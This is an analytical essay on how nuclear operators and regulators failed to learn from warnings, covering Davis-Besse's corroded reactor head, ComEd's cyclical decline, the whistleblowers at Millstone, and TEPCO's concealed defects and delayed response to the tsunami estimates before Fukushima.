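The reactor's lid, called the head, is a steel dome 6.63 inches thick. In reactors of this Babcock & Wilcox design, about 69 tubes called nozzles pass through it to carry the control rods. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the reaction by absorbing neutrons. If the water leaks out, it turns to steam and leaves the acid behind. Dry crystals do very little harm to steel, but a wet solution can dissolve it quickly.

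Engineers at the plant and the NRC expected any acid on the head to be dry, because the metal was above 500°F during operation. But a cracked nozzle can keep supplying fresh water beneath the dried acid. Tests in the early 1990s had shown that a leak too small for a plant's instruments to measure could remove about 4 inches of steel a year. Davis-Besse ran for two years between refuelling stops, so in the worst case acid could corrode through the whole head before the next stop.

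On 5 March 2002, a cracked nozzle tipped sideways while workers were repairing it, which could not have happened if the more than six inches of steel around it had been intact. They found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches that extended down to the stainless steel lining. The lining was about three-eighths of an inch thick and was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure. It had held, but NRC staff wrote that if it had failed, the reactor would have lost cooling water and the emergency systems would have started. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress, describes the corrosion as the most serious safety issue at an American commercial plant since Three Mile Island.

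| Year | What people learned |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Acid had corroded the reactor heads at Turkey Point in Florida and Salem in New Jersey |
| 1991 | A nozzle had cracked and leaked at Bugey in France |
| 1993 | INPO sent plants a detailed account of Bugey; the US industry and the NRC concluded that inspections would catch a leak in time |
| 1998 | Acid had dissolved nuts on a valve at Davis-Besse |
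| 2000 | Red, lava-like deposits were flowing from Davis-Besse's reactor head |
| 2001 | Nozzles at Oconee in South Carolina had cracked around their circumference, so that one could break off |

### What the operator had in hand

The closest precursor was the 1998 valve, where acid had dissolved 30% of one of the nuts that helped to hold it together, 93% of another and all of a third. The plant's staff correctly concluded that red or brown boric acid deposits mean steel is corroding. But in spring 2000 they found red-brown deposits on the reactor head and did not work out what these meant. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002) concludes that they should have found the damage by then. In May 2001, an engineer from the plant presented the lesson from the valve at an industry workshop.

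The plant gave its staff an hour's training on the subject after 1998, but some of the people who later cleaned the head did not receive it. In October 2000 a formal review found that the plant's response to the valve incident had been effective. This completed the last of the seven steps on paper, but the same kind of corrosion was continuing on a more important component.

Other signs appeared inside the containment building. Staff had to clean boric acid off the air coolers 28 times between November 1998 and February 2002. They blamed the first 17 cleanings on a change to some pipework, but the coolers kept clogging after they reversed it. Filters on the air monitors, which used to last a month, sometimes lasted a day. In 1999 a laboratory found fine rust in the filters and thought it probably came from a small steam leak. The plant responded in part by installing extra filters to remove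 the rust.

The head was difficult to inspect properly because a metal structure surrounded it and staff had to work through small holes at the base. Engineers proposed cutting larger openings in 1990. Managers cancelled the proposal in 1992, revived it in 1994 and then deferred it at least 11 times. During the 2000 refuelling stop, a crew washed the head for one day, and the equipment was removed before anyone had consulted the engineer in charge. Some managers knew that deposits remained. The plant's quality auditors praised the cleaning as thorough without having seen the head or the videotapes of it. Between 1991 and 2001, the plant cut its engineering staff from 218 to 123.

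The operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), produced two explanations. In May 2002 it summarised the cause as inadequate inspection of the head (*Root Cause Analysis of the Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, 2002). A second team conducted more than 120 interviews to find out why people had not recognised what they were seeing. FENOC's *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002) attributes that failure to managers who, from the mid-1990s, focused on production and assumed that meeting the minimum legal requirements made the plant safe. Staff had come to treat problems as minor until somebody proved them serious, and senior people's bonuses rewarded production more than safety. The first explanation would support only single-loop learning, such as a better inspection procedure, while the second allows double-loop learning.

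FENOC also ran the Perry plant in Ohio and Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania. Its remedies for Davis-Besse included the company's own decision-making process and a programme of regular observation by managers. Perry and Beaver Valley already used the observation programme, but headquarters had evidently not made it standard at Davis-Besse.

The second team thought the plant's process for handling outside information was adequate and that people had failed to apply what they received. The NRC's task force, however, found that the plant had no dependable way of turning reports from the owners of similar reactors into actions, and that several engineers had never absorbed the 1993 report on nozzle cracking. The plant finished dealing with a report of cracking at Oconee only after it had discovered its own cavity. On this evidence, the process was weak as well.

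### What INPO and the regulator had in hand

INPO had issued 18 documents since 1981, most of them about the corrosive effects of boric acid. In 1993, nine years before the Davis-Besse incident, it sent plants a detailed description of the crack at Bugey and asked them to look for further ways of detecting cracks. Much less is known about whether INPO's evaluators noticed that Davis-Besse had not applied this lesson, because their evaluations are confidential. The task force says that outside reviewers, whom it does not identify, saw a long history of leaks at the plant but did not connect the symptoms.

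INPO's verdict afterwards became public only because somebody leaked it to the *New York Times* in November 2002, according to the radio report *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer, 2002). INPO had warned its members that putting production ahead of safety could be a wider problem in the industry. Its spokesman would not discuss the details. The warning was blunter than a public document might have been, which is an argument for confidentiality, but people living near other nuclear plants also had an interest in knowing about it.

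The NRC had issued 17 notices of its own on boric acid since 1980. It had audited Davis-Besse's programme for controlling the acid and rated it satisfactory, with two suggested improvements. Nobody at the NRC checked whether the plant had made them, and the plant had no record of doing so. In 1991 the agency wrote a procedure for inspecting such programmes, but it never used the procedure at Davis-Besse and cancelled it in 2001 because inspectors rarely used it anywhere.

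After Bugey, French regulators worried about broken nozzles and acid damage to the head. They required plants to remove the insulation and inspect the head at every refuelling stop, and they doubted that anyone could predict which nozzles would crack. The American industry and the NRC continued to rely on such predictions. According to the task force's working notes in the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002), the NRC never asked the French why they were replacing whole reactor heads. In 1993 the NRC recommended that American plants consider more sensitive leak detectors, but none installed them for this purpose. According to Schaefer, about a dozen European and Canadian plants had been using such a system for a decade.

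The NRC had also weakened its own ability to retain lessons. After Three Mile Island, it created an office to study operating experience over the long term. In 1999, after two reviews that looked mainly at efficiency, it abolished the office to save effort and divided the work among other offices.

NRC regional staff heard about the clogged coolers and filters at daily meetings for about three years. The NRC's resident inspector learned of the deposits on the head in 2000 but did not follow them up or tell a supervisor. GAO concluded that the NRC should have identified the corrosion, and that its inspectors had known of the signs but not recognised their importance. The NRC (2004) replied that a draft of GAO's report did not give a balanced view. GAO's main conclusion is still close to that of the NRC's own task force, which considered the damage preventable.

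The three parties also relied on each other in a circle. The reactor owners assumed in their analysis that plants would fix leaks and clean the head at each refuelling. The NRC accepted the analysis without checking whether plants did so. At Davis-Besse, an engineer pointed out in 1994 that the plant might have wrongly closed its commitment to better inspections. The plant dismissed the concern, saying that the NRC had accepted its existing inspections and had only recommended better ones. Nobody had looked at the head, but each party had some reason to think the problem was being dealt with.

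The last opportunity came in the autumn of 2001. After the discovery at Oconee, the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. By the end of November every other Babcock & Wilcox reactor had found cracks, so Davis-Besse very probably had them too. FENOC wanted to wait until spring. NRC staff began to prepare an order to shut the plant, but accepted a compromise date of 16 February. They questioned what FENOC told them about past inspections, but did not examine the records or videotapes themselves. The NRC later fined FENOC more than $5 million. In 2006 the company admitted that employees had made false statements to the agency, and paid $28 million to avoid prosecution.

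FENOC and the NRC later disagreed about how much warning the plant had had. A consultant's report, which FENOC used in an insurance claim, suggested that staff could not have found the leak before the 2000 refuelling stop. The NRC challenged this. In its *Response to Demand for Information* (2007), FENOC stood by its original analyses and said it had not meant to suggest that a clean head would have made no difference.

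The system for sharing lessons deserves some credit. FENOC found the cavity because of inspections that the NRC had demanded after Oconee, so a lesson from one company's plant reached another's. The lining was still holding by then, although that was partly luck. Earlier leaks from nozzles of this material had caused no serious corrosion, which made the danger easier to dismiss.

### INPO and the regulator in 2025 and 2026

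The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* page. INPO still evaluates plants, and it contributed its own account of the industry's safety work to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the US government published in May 2026.

According to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, the NRC placed 90 of 95 reactors in its highest rating category for 2025 and the other five in the second. These ratings are somewhat reassuring, but a high rating is weaker evidence of safety where inspectors may have missed something.

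The NRC is under pressure to inspect more efficiently. A 2025 presidential order directs it to revise its oversight of reactors to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". In a paper to the commissioners, NRC staff seek approval for changes that they argue would free inspectors for more important matters. The staff also asked to suspend some of the agency's checks on its own oversight for 2024 and 2025, including the annual report to the commissioners, because a 2024 law already required similar reviews (Aird, *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*).

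Some of these changes may well be sensible, since time spent on trivial matters can't be spent on a corroding reactor head. But the NRC also had efficiency in mind when it closed its operating experience office in 1999 and cancelled its boric acid inspections in 2001. INPO could take on more of the work if the NRC does less, but plants may be less willing to listen to it if Rees is right that its influence depends on a strong regulator.

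## Commonwealth Edison and Northeast Utilities: repeated decline at operators of several nuclear stations

FENOC had left Davis-Besse without a programme that its two other stations already used. Commonwealth Edison (ComEd), which ran twelve reactors at six stations in Illinois, had more trouble keeping its stations to the same standard. When its managers improved one station, another often got worse. Managers at Northeast Utilities, which ran Millstone and Connecticut Yankee in Connecticut, did not want to hear bad news from engineers. By the end of 1996, both companies had several idle reactors, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had known of serious problems at both for years.

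### ComEd's cycle, station by station

In January 1997 the NRC demanded that ComEd explain why it should be trusted to run six nuclear stations. The NRC acted under 10 CFR 50.54(f), which lets it require a sworn answer before deciding whether to change, suspend or revoke a licence. Its letter, *Request for Information Pursuant to 10 CFR 50.54(f) Regarding Safety Performance* (1997), includes a ten-year history of the stations on its watch list of plants that needed extra attention. A "trending letter" was a milder warning that a plant's performance was declining. The last column below gives the view NRC staff presented that April, taken from the transcript of *Meeting with Commonwealth Edison on Response to 10 CFR 50.54 (F) Letter* (1997).

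| Station | Warnings, 1986 to January 1997 | NRC staff's view in April 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Dresden | Watch list 1987–88 and from January 1992 | Improving |
| LaSalle | Watch list 1986; trending letters 1994; watch list again from January 1997 | Both reactors idle, problems in several areas |
| Zion | Watch list 1991–93 and again from January 1997 | Both reactors idle, serious operator errors |
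| Quad Cities | Trending letters 1994 and 1995 | Improving for six months |
| Braidwood | None | Good |
| Byron | None | Good to excellent, with a slight decline |

This pattern is called cyclical performance, which Callan (1997), in *Response to Staff Requirements Memorandum of May 20, 1997, Regarding Cyclical Declines*, defined as a decline serious enough to need the agency's attention, then an improvement, then another decline. (Joseph Callan was the NRC's most senior staff official.)

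The clearest shift in performance between stations came after 1993, when ComEd brought in outside managers and wrote improvement plans for Dresden, Quad Cities and LaSalle. Dresden and Quad Cities got better, while LaSalle and Zion got much worse. But Dresden, LaSalle and Quad Cities were all in trouble together in 1994, so the stations were not simply alternating between improvement and decline. Some of the recoveries may also have been regression to the mean. A station goes on a watch list when it is at its worst, so it will probably improve a little whatever its owner does.

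Byron and Braidwood avoided trouble throughout. They were ComEd's newest stations, but LaSalle's first reactor had entered service less than two years before Byron's, so age explains only part of the difference. Reactor type does not explain the difference, since Zion used the same basic type as Byron and Braidwood.

### Where the money went and what headquarters could see

ComEd (1997) admitted in its reply that in the early 1990s it had given the most money to the stations that seemed to be in the most trouble. It had meant to leave enough for the others, but had since concluded that every station needed more. This admission makes it more plausible that helping one station harmed another. The board raised the nuclear operating budget by 28%, from the $802 million first planned for 1996 to $1,028 million for 1997.

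Good managers were scarce too. ComEd promoted its nuclear managers from within until 1992, when it began to recruit outsiders. In 1997 it conceded that the outsiders were too few to sustain improvement at six sites without stronger systems to support them.

Giving the most help to the weakest station makes sense if headquarters can see what the other stations lose as a result. ComEd's headquarters could not easily see this because each station had developed its own performance measures. ComEd acknowledged that it had not always been apparent how the stations differed or whether each was improving or declining.

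In the autumn of 1996 ComEd sent seven outside consultants to LaSalle and Zion. They spent three weeks reading existing inspections, assessments and corrective action records, and then two weeks at each site. Most of the weaknesses they reported were already in those documents, but the company had failed to recognise their importance and fix them. The consultants also found that ComEd's internal oversight had not evaluated the plants well enough to influence managers.

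When Shirley Jackson, the NRC's chairman, visited LaSalle in March 1997, she heard that some employees had lost so much confidence in the corrective action programme that they no longer reported problems. ComEd's managers told her that investigations had often led to fixes for symptoms rather than causes, and that each site ran its programme differently.

### What ComEd promised

ComEd proposed to manage the stations as a group. It chose 25 indicators, seven of which compared its stations with the rest of the industry, and set a goal of beating the industry average at every station by 2000. For example, more than one unplanned automatic shutdown per reactor per year would require action. A station that missed a target would have to explain why after one month and write a plan after two, and headquarters would send in a team after three.

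Under this plan, the station's vice president and the chief nuclear operating officer could reset a target if they thought a deviation was temporarily acceptable, as long as they told the chief nuclear officer. Managers sometimes need to correct a badly chosen target, but this rule also let them make a departure from the norm look normal.

ComEd also set up peer groups, in which people from all six sites and headquarters agreed on a common way of doing a job. They designed a single corrective action programme, tried first at Byron, which ComEd planned to have at every site by the end of the year. The board's nuclear committee got its own office at the nuclear division, a full-time engineer, and a new chairman who had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme.

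An error at Zion in February 1997 was an early test of the new arrangements. During a shutdown, an operator tried to restart the nuclear reaction by pulling out control rods continuously, contrary to procedure. By late April ComEd had issued new rules to all six control rooms that allowed operators to withdraw rods only with a supervisor beside them giving specific directions. Every licensed operator also had to discuss the error face to face with a senior manager. ComEd had shared the lesson quickly, though it was too early to know whether the change would last.

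The NRC's commissioners had heard plans from ComEd before, and Jackson asked, "What is different this time?" Nils Diaz complained that the company had offered many commitments but little detail about how they would work. Edward McGaffigan told ComEd's executives that people in the industry were privately saying the company still had substantial management problems, and he suggested that the executives get a frank peer review. Despite INPO's peer evaluations, these people had apparently been franker with a regulator than with ComEd. The NRC staff considered ComEd's plans reasonable if the company carried them out well, and the commissioners asked for figures.

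### How the regulator had contributed

Callan told the commissioners that when a station declined, the NRC sent more inspectors and took enforcement action, and the station improved slightly, "but at a cost" of a decline at another. If he was right, the NRC's pressure helped drive the cycle, because it gave ComEd a reason to move people and money to whichever station the agency was watching.

More inspection would not have solved this. Zion, Dresden and LaSalle each received almost 10,000 hours of direct inspection in the year to April 1997, about twice the average for a two-reactor station. Callan said that the inspection programme was not equipped to judge a company by looking at several of its stations together, and that the letter to ComEd was perhaps the first time the agency had done so systematically.

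The NRC had known about ComEd's problems for years. A staff paper of June 1992 discussed the company's many improvement programmes that had not fully worked, and the commissioners met the company in 1994, 1995 and 1996 to discuss lasting improvement. They issued their demand only after two more stations had declined.

Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Growing Nuclear Safety Problems Expand NRC's Watch List* (1997) reports that 14 reactors were on the list that winter, the most in about ten years. The commissioners asked their staff whether the agency was missing early signs of decline. In October Callan replied that the agency's existing powers were sufficient but it could get better at identifying declines, and the staff began to study whether a company's financial stress could serve as an early warning. In 2000 the NRC replaced the watch list with an oversight process under which Davis-Besse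 did well until 2002. Like the list, that process rates individual plants rather than companies.

### Recovery and the Exelon fleet

ComEd hired Oliver Kingsley from the Tennessee Valley Authority in late 1997 to run its nuclear stations, and permanently closed Zion in January 1998. ComEd's parent company merged with PECO in October 2000 to form Exelon. PECO had also been through decline and recovery at its Peach Bottom station, which the NRC had shut in 1987.

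Exelon extended the approach ComEd had begun, using common procedures, indicators and training at all its stations. Specialists at headquarters each followed one field, such as maintenance, at every site. Miller's *Maximizing Electrical Output at ComEd Nuclear Stations* reports that the merged company also planned to group its stations by region, with ComEd's in a Midwest group. Common procedures make it easier to transfer lessons because staff at each site already work in the same way, but they can also spread a bad procedure to every site at once.

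Exelon published capacity factors, the share of maximum possible output that its stations actually produced, for the years around the merger:

| | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former ComEd stations | 49% | 65% | 89% | 93% | 95% |
| Former PECO stations | 90% | 86% | 93% | 92% | 93% |

ComEd's stations had made most of their recovery by 1999, so the merger cannot have caused it. John Rowe, who became ComEd's chief executive in 1998, told the NRC in March 1999 that some of the earlier trouble had come from inconsistent management and direction. New leadership is a plausible explanation, but the figures exaggerate its effect. Four of ComEd's twelve reactors, those at LaSalle and Zion, were idle for all or nearly all of 1997. If the reactors were of equal size, the other eight must have averaged about

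49% ÷ (8/12) ≈ 74%.

On this rough estimate, 25 of the 46 points gained by 2001 came from restarting LaSalle and dropping Zion from the average, and the other 21 came from running reactors better. Output also rose nationally, from 71% in 1997 to 89% in 2001 according to the US Energy Information Administration, though idle reactors had held down the 1997 figure too. Kingsley told a Senate subcommittee in 2001 that the whole industry had a record of safe and improving operation. ComEd's larger budget and approaching competition in electricity markets probably also contributed.

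Exelon has a stronger claim to have prevented a relapse. Its 17 reactors had an average capacity factor of 93.9% in 2010, which Exelon (2011) reported as the eighth year in a row above 93%. ComEd had never been that consistent, although an average over 17 reactors can hide a decline at one of them.

As at Davis-Besse, output could stay high while equipment was failing. At Quad Cities, part of a steam dryer failed in one reactor in 2002, after Exelon had raised the plant's power. Steam dryers remove water droplets from the steam before it reaches the turbine. Dryers in both reactors failed in 2003, yet these repeated failures at one station barely affected the fleet's average output.

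### George Galatis and the fuel pool at Millstone

Millstone, a station with three reactors, had an excellent reputation for many years. Its managers took pride in their technical skill and, according to Carroll and colleagues, assumed they knew everything they needed to know.

In 1992 George Galatis, a senior engineer at Northeast Utilities, questioned how the company handled used fuel at Millstone's Unit 1. During refuelling, workers move used fuel, which is still hot, to a deep pool of cooled water. The plant's safety analysis assumed that they would normally wait 250 hours after shutdown and then move about a third of the fuel. In practice they had routinely moved all of it, sometimes after as little as 65 hours. Starting that early could save the company nearly eight days of lost production. But by a standard approximation, fuel gives off about one and a half times as much heat after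 65 hours as after 250. If the pool's cooling had failed, staff would have had less time to restore it before the water boiled.

Galatis pressed managers about this for years, and in August 1995 he and a campaign group petitioned the NRC. *Time* magazine put the story on its cover in March 1996. The physical danger was probably modest, and the NRC approved transfers of the whole core in November 1995 after the company submitted a new analysis. Northeast Utilities could presumably have sought permission much earlier. The affair mattered because it led people to check whether the plants matched the documents their licences were based on, and because of how the company had treated Galatis, an engineer who was right.

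Other engineers had similar experiences. Paul Blanch had raised concerns about faulty pressure transmitters, a type that many American plants used, and in 1993 the NRC fined Northeast Utilities $100,000 for harassing him. In January 1996 the company laid off about 100 nuclear staff, some of whom had raised safety concerns.

The economists Paul MacAvoy and Jean Rosenthal, in *Corporate Profit and Nuclear Safety* (2005), blame a strategy of cutting costs to prepare for competition. In their account, managers held down spending on the plants and let unfinished repairs and engineering work accumulate. Their explanation fits the timing, but many utilities faced the same pressure without having all their reactors idle. Cost cutting would have done less damage if managers had listened to the engineers who could see its effects.

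The NRC had also tolerated the decline. Its inspector general reported in December 1995 that the agency had failed to regulate Unit 1 adequately, because staff knew about the fuel transfers but had not checked whether the licence allowed them. The NRC also knew from the 1993 fine that the company punished people for speaking up, but it did not order changes until three years later.

### The 1996 shutdowns and the independent monitors

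Millstone Unit 1 stopped for refuelling in November 1995 and never ran again. Unit 2 shut down in February 1996 and Unit 3 in March. Inspectors found that some valves at Unit 2 had gone untested for three years without anybody noticing, and the NRC criticised managers for responding weakly to audits. Connecticut Yankee shut down in July. Weeks later, nitrogen leaked into its reactor vessel and displaced cooling water for several days before operators noticed. The owners closed the plant permanently in December.

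An NRC review published in October 1996 concluded that Northeast Utilities' management already knew about every problem it identified, much as the consultants later found at ComEd. According to Modern Power Systems' *NRC recommends 2 million fine for Northeast Utilities after safety violations*, the agency later proposed its largest fine to date, citing arrogant management, discrimination against employees and repeated failure to correct known problems. The company did not contest the fine but said the violations reflected old standards.

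The NRC issued two orders requiring outside checks. The first, in August 1996, made the company hire independent engineers to verify that it had corrected its design problems. The second, in October, concerned the employee concerns programme, through which staff could raise safety problems outside the normal chain of command. The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company's Implementation* (1996) required the company to write a plan for resolving concerns and preventing retaliation, and to hire an independent monitor to oversee the plan. The company could not restart any reactor at Millstone until it had done so. It paid the monitor, which is a conflict of interest, but the NRC had to approve the choice and also made its own assessment.

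### How Millstone rebuilt trust

Carroll and Hatakenaka's *Driving Organizational Change in the Midst of Crisis* follows the recovery over several years. Bruce Kenyon arrived as head of the nuclear business in September 1996 and replaced most of the top managers. At his first public meeting with the NRC, he called the organisation "essentially dysfunctional". McGaffigan told ComEd's executives that Kenyon also had staff assess the managers above them, and that many of those rated in the lowest 10% had left.

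Kenyon strengthened the concerns programme and agreed to a separate panel of employees that reported directly to him. Its members argued with each other and with management but eventually found a useful role. When managers dismissed two contractors, supposedly for poor performance, the head of the concerns programme produced evidence that the dismissals were improper, and Kenyon quickly reversed them. The vice president for operations, who had been tired of "whiners" and had not believed that anyone would harass a colleague over safety, called the episode a watershed. The company then set up a board of senior managers to review every disciplinary action, with a member of the employee panel observing.

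Managers were also trained to tell whether people kept quiet because they feared reprisal or because they expected nothing to happen. These reasons need different remedies, since protecting people from punishment does not help much if they think nobody will fix the problem.

The NRC had given no guidance on how to demonstrate a healthy working environment, so the company had to develop its own tests. It had to show that employees were willing to raise concerns, that line managers resolved them, that the concerns programme worked, and that managers could recognise and deal with harassment. The evidence included staff surveys, interviews and records of how the company had handled individual cases. NRC staff also assessed the company's internal oversight and quality assurance before Unit 3 restarted, and decided how to monitor work that could wait until after the restart.

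Two of these tests concern what happens after somebody speaks up, which makes them more useful than a count of reports. However, surveys and interviews can show that people feel able to report a hazard, but not that they will notice one. The study also covers only one station, where the leaders were new and the owner was close to bankruptcy, so it cannot show which of the changes mattered most. The reversed dismissals are still persuasive evidence, because managers lost some authority as a result and staff could see it happen.

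Unit 3 restarted in the summer of 1998 and Unit 2 in 1999. The NRC kept the outside monitor in place until March 1999, when four commissioners voted to close the order and Jackson disapproved in part, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999). The monitor could therefore check for about eight months whether managers at Millstone still listened once Unit 3 was earning money again.

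## Tokyo Electric Power: falsified records, tsunami warnings and security failures

Staff at Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), Japan's largest utility, hid problems from the government for years at every nuclear station the company ran, whereas engineers at Northeast Utilities had reported problems to managers who did not want to hear about them. TEPCO had 17 reactors: six at Fukushima Daiichi and four at Fukushima Daini, about 12 kilometres apart on the Pacific coast, and seven at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa on the Sea of Japan. Between 2002 and 2023 it made reforms after a falsification scandal, an earthquake, three meltdowns and a series of security failures. Some of these reforms were good, but they mostly dealt with the kind of hazard that had just caused trouble.

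### Falsified inspection records

In 2000 Kei Sugaoka, a former inspector for TEPCO's contractor General Electric, told the Japanese government that TEPCO had concealed cracks in a steam dryer at Fukushima Daiichi. Officials gave Sugaoka's name to TEPCO and took two years to make the case public. In August 2002 the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), announced 29 suspected cases of falsification across TEPCO's three nuclear stations, dating from the late 1980s and the 1990s. Many of the cases involved cracks in the core shroud, a steel cylinder around the fuel. Staff had also cheated on a leak test of one reactor's containment by pumping in air. The chairman and the president resigned, and by April 2003 TEPCO had shut all 17 of its reactors for inspection.

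Most of the cracks posed no immediate danger, which helps to explain why staff hid them. Japanese rules required parts in service to meet the standard for new ones, so reporting even a harmless crack could lead to a long shutdown. Engineers came to rely on their own judgement that a part was safe. This resembles normalisation of deviance, except that TEPCO's staff knew they were breaking rules.

The government changed the law in 2003 so that operators could assess a crack and keep running if it was safe. TEPCO adopted a code of ethics, strengthened its internal audits and promised openness. These remedies were sensible because they removed a reason to lie as well as punishing lies. But TEPCO did not disclose until 2007, after the government had ordered power companies to search their records, that five control rods had slipped out of a shut-down reactor at Fukushima Daiichi in 1978, probably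 starting a chain reaction that lasted more than seven hours. Three rods slipped out in a similar way at Hokuriku Electric's Shika plant in 1999, and that company hid its incident too. If TEPCO had reported the 1978 event, other companies could have had 21 years to learn from it before the Shika incident.

The reforms after 2002 dealt with whether staff honestly reported the defects they found, but did not make anyone responsible for looking for dangers that the plants' designers had underestimated.

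### The 2007 earthquake

On 16 July 2007 an earthquake shook Kashiwazaki-Kariwa up to two and a half times as hard as its designers had allowed for. The running reactors shut down safely, but a transformer caught fire and burned for about two hours. The earthquake had broken the pipes that supplied the fire hydrants, and a jammed door kept staff out of the emergency response room. No reactor at the station restarted until May 2009.

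TEPCO reinforced equipment at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and successfully applied lessons from that plant at Fukushima Daiichi. According to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014), it installed a fire suppression system at Fukushima Daiichi that could also inject water into the reactors, and built an earthquake-resistant building for the emergency response centre. Both helped the staff in March 2011, when the building was eight months old.

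The earthquake also delayed work on tsunamis. In 2006 the government had revised its guide to earthquake design, with a clear statement on tsunami safety, and told operators to recheck their plants. According to TEPCO's timeline, the company submitted an interim report in March 2008 and left the tsunami for the final one. It did the same in its 2009 reports on the other Fukushima reactors, as it acknowledged in 2012. The planned date for the final report slipped from 2009 to 2016. The *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) of the government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations names the workload of the earthquake rechecks as one reason why nobody introduced wider risk analysis of natural hazards earlier.

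### Warnings about flooding

On the night of 27 December 1999 a storm drove water over the dyke at Blayais, a nuclear station on an estuary in south-west France. Water ran through underground passages into the basements of two reactors and disabled emergency cooling pumps. The operator, Électricité de France, had already concluded that the dyke needed raising but had postponed the work. The reactors stayed safe because enough equipment survived. Afterwards the company reassessed the flood risk at all its nuclear stations, raised defences and sealed openings. It made a similar company-wide check two decades later, when it searched for cracked pipes.

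Blayais had shown that one flood can disable several safety systems at once, because designers tend to put them all in the basement. TEPCO had a smaller case in 1991, when a corroded pipe leaked seawater into a basement at Fukushima Daiichi and disabled an emergency generator. After the Indian Ocean tsunami flooded a pump at a nuclear plant near Madras in December 2004, NISA and the operators set up a study group. In 2006 TEPCO told the group that water one metre above the ground at one of the Fukushima Daiichi reactors would cut off all power. Both the company and the regulator therefore knew what a large tsunami would do, but they disagreed with some scientists about whether one would come.

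TEPCO originally designed Fukushima Daiichi for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, based on waves from the 1960 earthquake in Chile. In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a new method, which gave 5.7 metres. TEPCO responded by raising seawater pumps at Fukushima Daiichi and making parts of the buildings at Fukushima Daini watertight, but it did not take both measures at both stations.

That July, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. NISA asked TEPCO to calculate the tsunami such an earthquake would cause. According to an email that emerged in later lawsuits, TEPCO's staff resisted for about 40 minutes, and NISA gave way.

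### How the 15.7-metre estimate moved through management

TEPCO finally had the calculation made in 2008 for the earthquake recheck. It gave waves of up to 10.2 metres at the shore and water reaching 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site. The main buildings of Units 1 to 4 stood at 10 metres.

The company's tsunami specialists expected to build defences. On 10 June 2008 they briefed Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, who asked about permits and costs. They came back on 31 July with an estimate of tens of billions of yen for a seawall. Muto decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the matter first. Makoto Takao, one of the specialists, later testified that the decision was so unexpected that the strength went out of him.

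In September, headquarters staff briefed managers at Fukushima Daiichi with a document saying that tsunami measures were unavoidable, and then collected the copies. In February 2009, a manager mentioned the possibility of a 14-metre tsunami at a meeting that the chairman attended. TEPCO kept using the Society's method, so its official estimate that year was only 6.1 metres, and it again raised some pumps to match that estimate. TEPCO gave NISA the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

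The information therefore travelled quite far inside TEPCO, and the failure came at problem recognition, the second of the seven steps. Muto had some reason to want a further study. But TEPCO, like Babcock & Wilcox in 1978, demanded proof of the new danger and changed nothing in the meantime, although the study would take about three years. The Society's tsunami committee was a poor choice of referee, since many of its members worked for power companies.

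TEPCO staff gave the National Research Council three reasons for waiting. They had no record of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima, the Society and government agencies did not recognise a large tsunami source there, and the source of a great tsunami in 869 was still uncertain. The second reason is only partly true, because the Headquarters that had issued the warning was a government body. The National Research Council found TEPCO's lack of urgency puzzling, since the company had acted promptly on earthquakes. One difference is that TEPCO's managers had lived through the earthquake but knew of the tsunami only from a calculation. Another is that money was short, because Kashiwazaki-Kariwa was idle and TEPCO was making a loss. A former manager told prosecutors that executives had feared that the authorities would make them shut Fukushima Daiichi as well until the defences were ready.

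How much weight did the warning deserve in 2008? The Headquarters counted three such earthquakes along the trench in about 400 years, or one every 133 years. 失敗学会, Japan's Association for the Study of Failure, cites its estimate of a 20% chance within 30 years, which follows from that rate:

1 − e^(−30/133) ≈ 0.20.

For the stretch off Fukushima alone, the Headquarters estimated one every 530 years. Suppose that a sceptical manager gave the Headquarters only a 10% chance of being right, and that such an earthquake would flood the site and damage the reactors. The yearly chance of an accident was then

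0.1 × 1/530 ≈ 1/5,300.

In 2006 Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission proposed that core damage should happen no more than about once in 10,000 reactor-years. Even the sceptic should have concluded that the chance of core damage from a tsunami alone was nearly twice that limit. The accident has cost more than 20 trillion yen, so at that probability it would have been worth spending nearly 4 billion yen a year to avoid it. Given the scientific doubt, it was reasonable to start with cheap measures, but not to take none.

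### The accident and the plants that escaped

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the power lines to Fukushima Daiichi. The emergency generators started, but about 50 minutes later the main tsunami flooded most of them, along with batteries and switchgear. Three reactors melted down, and hydrogen explosions wrecked the buildings of Units 1, 3 and 4. About 160,000 people fled (Yamaguchi, 2026, *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*). Operators saved Units 5 and 6 using an air-cooled generator at Unit 6 that had stayed dry, along with its switchgear.

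The National Research Council compared the heights of the waves and the plants:

| Station | Operator | Tsunami | Main site | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onagawa | Tohoku Electric | 13 m | 14.8 m | Safe shutdown |
| Fukushima Daiichi | TEPCO | 13 m | 10 m (Units 1–4), 13 m (Units 5–6) | Three meltdowns |
| Fukushima Daini | TEPCO | 9 m | 12 m | Safe shutdown after emergency repairs |
| Tokai Daini | Japan Atomic Power | 5.4 m | 8 m | Safe shutdown |

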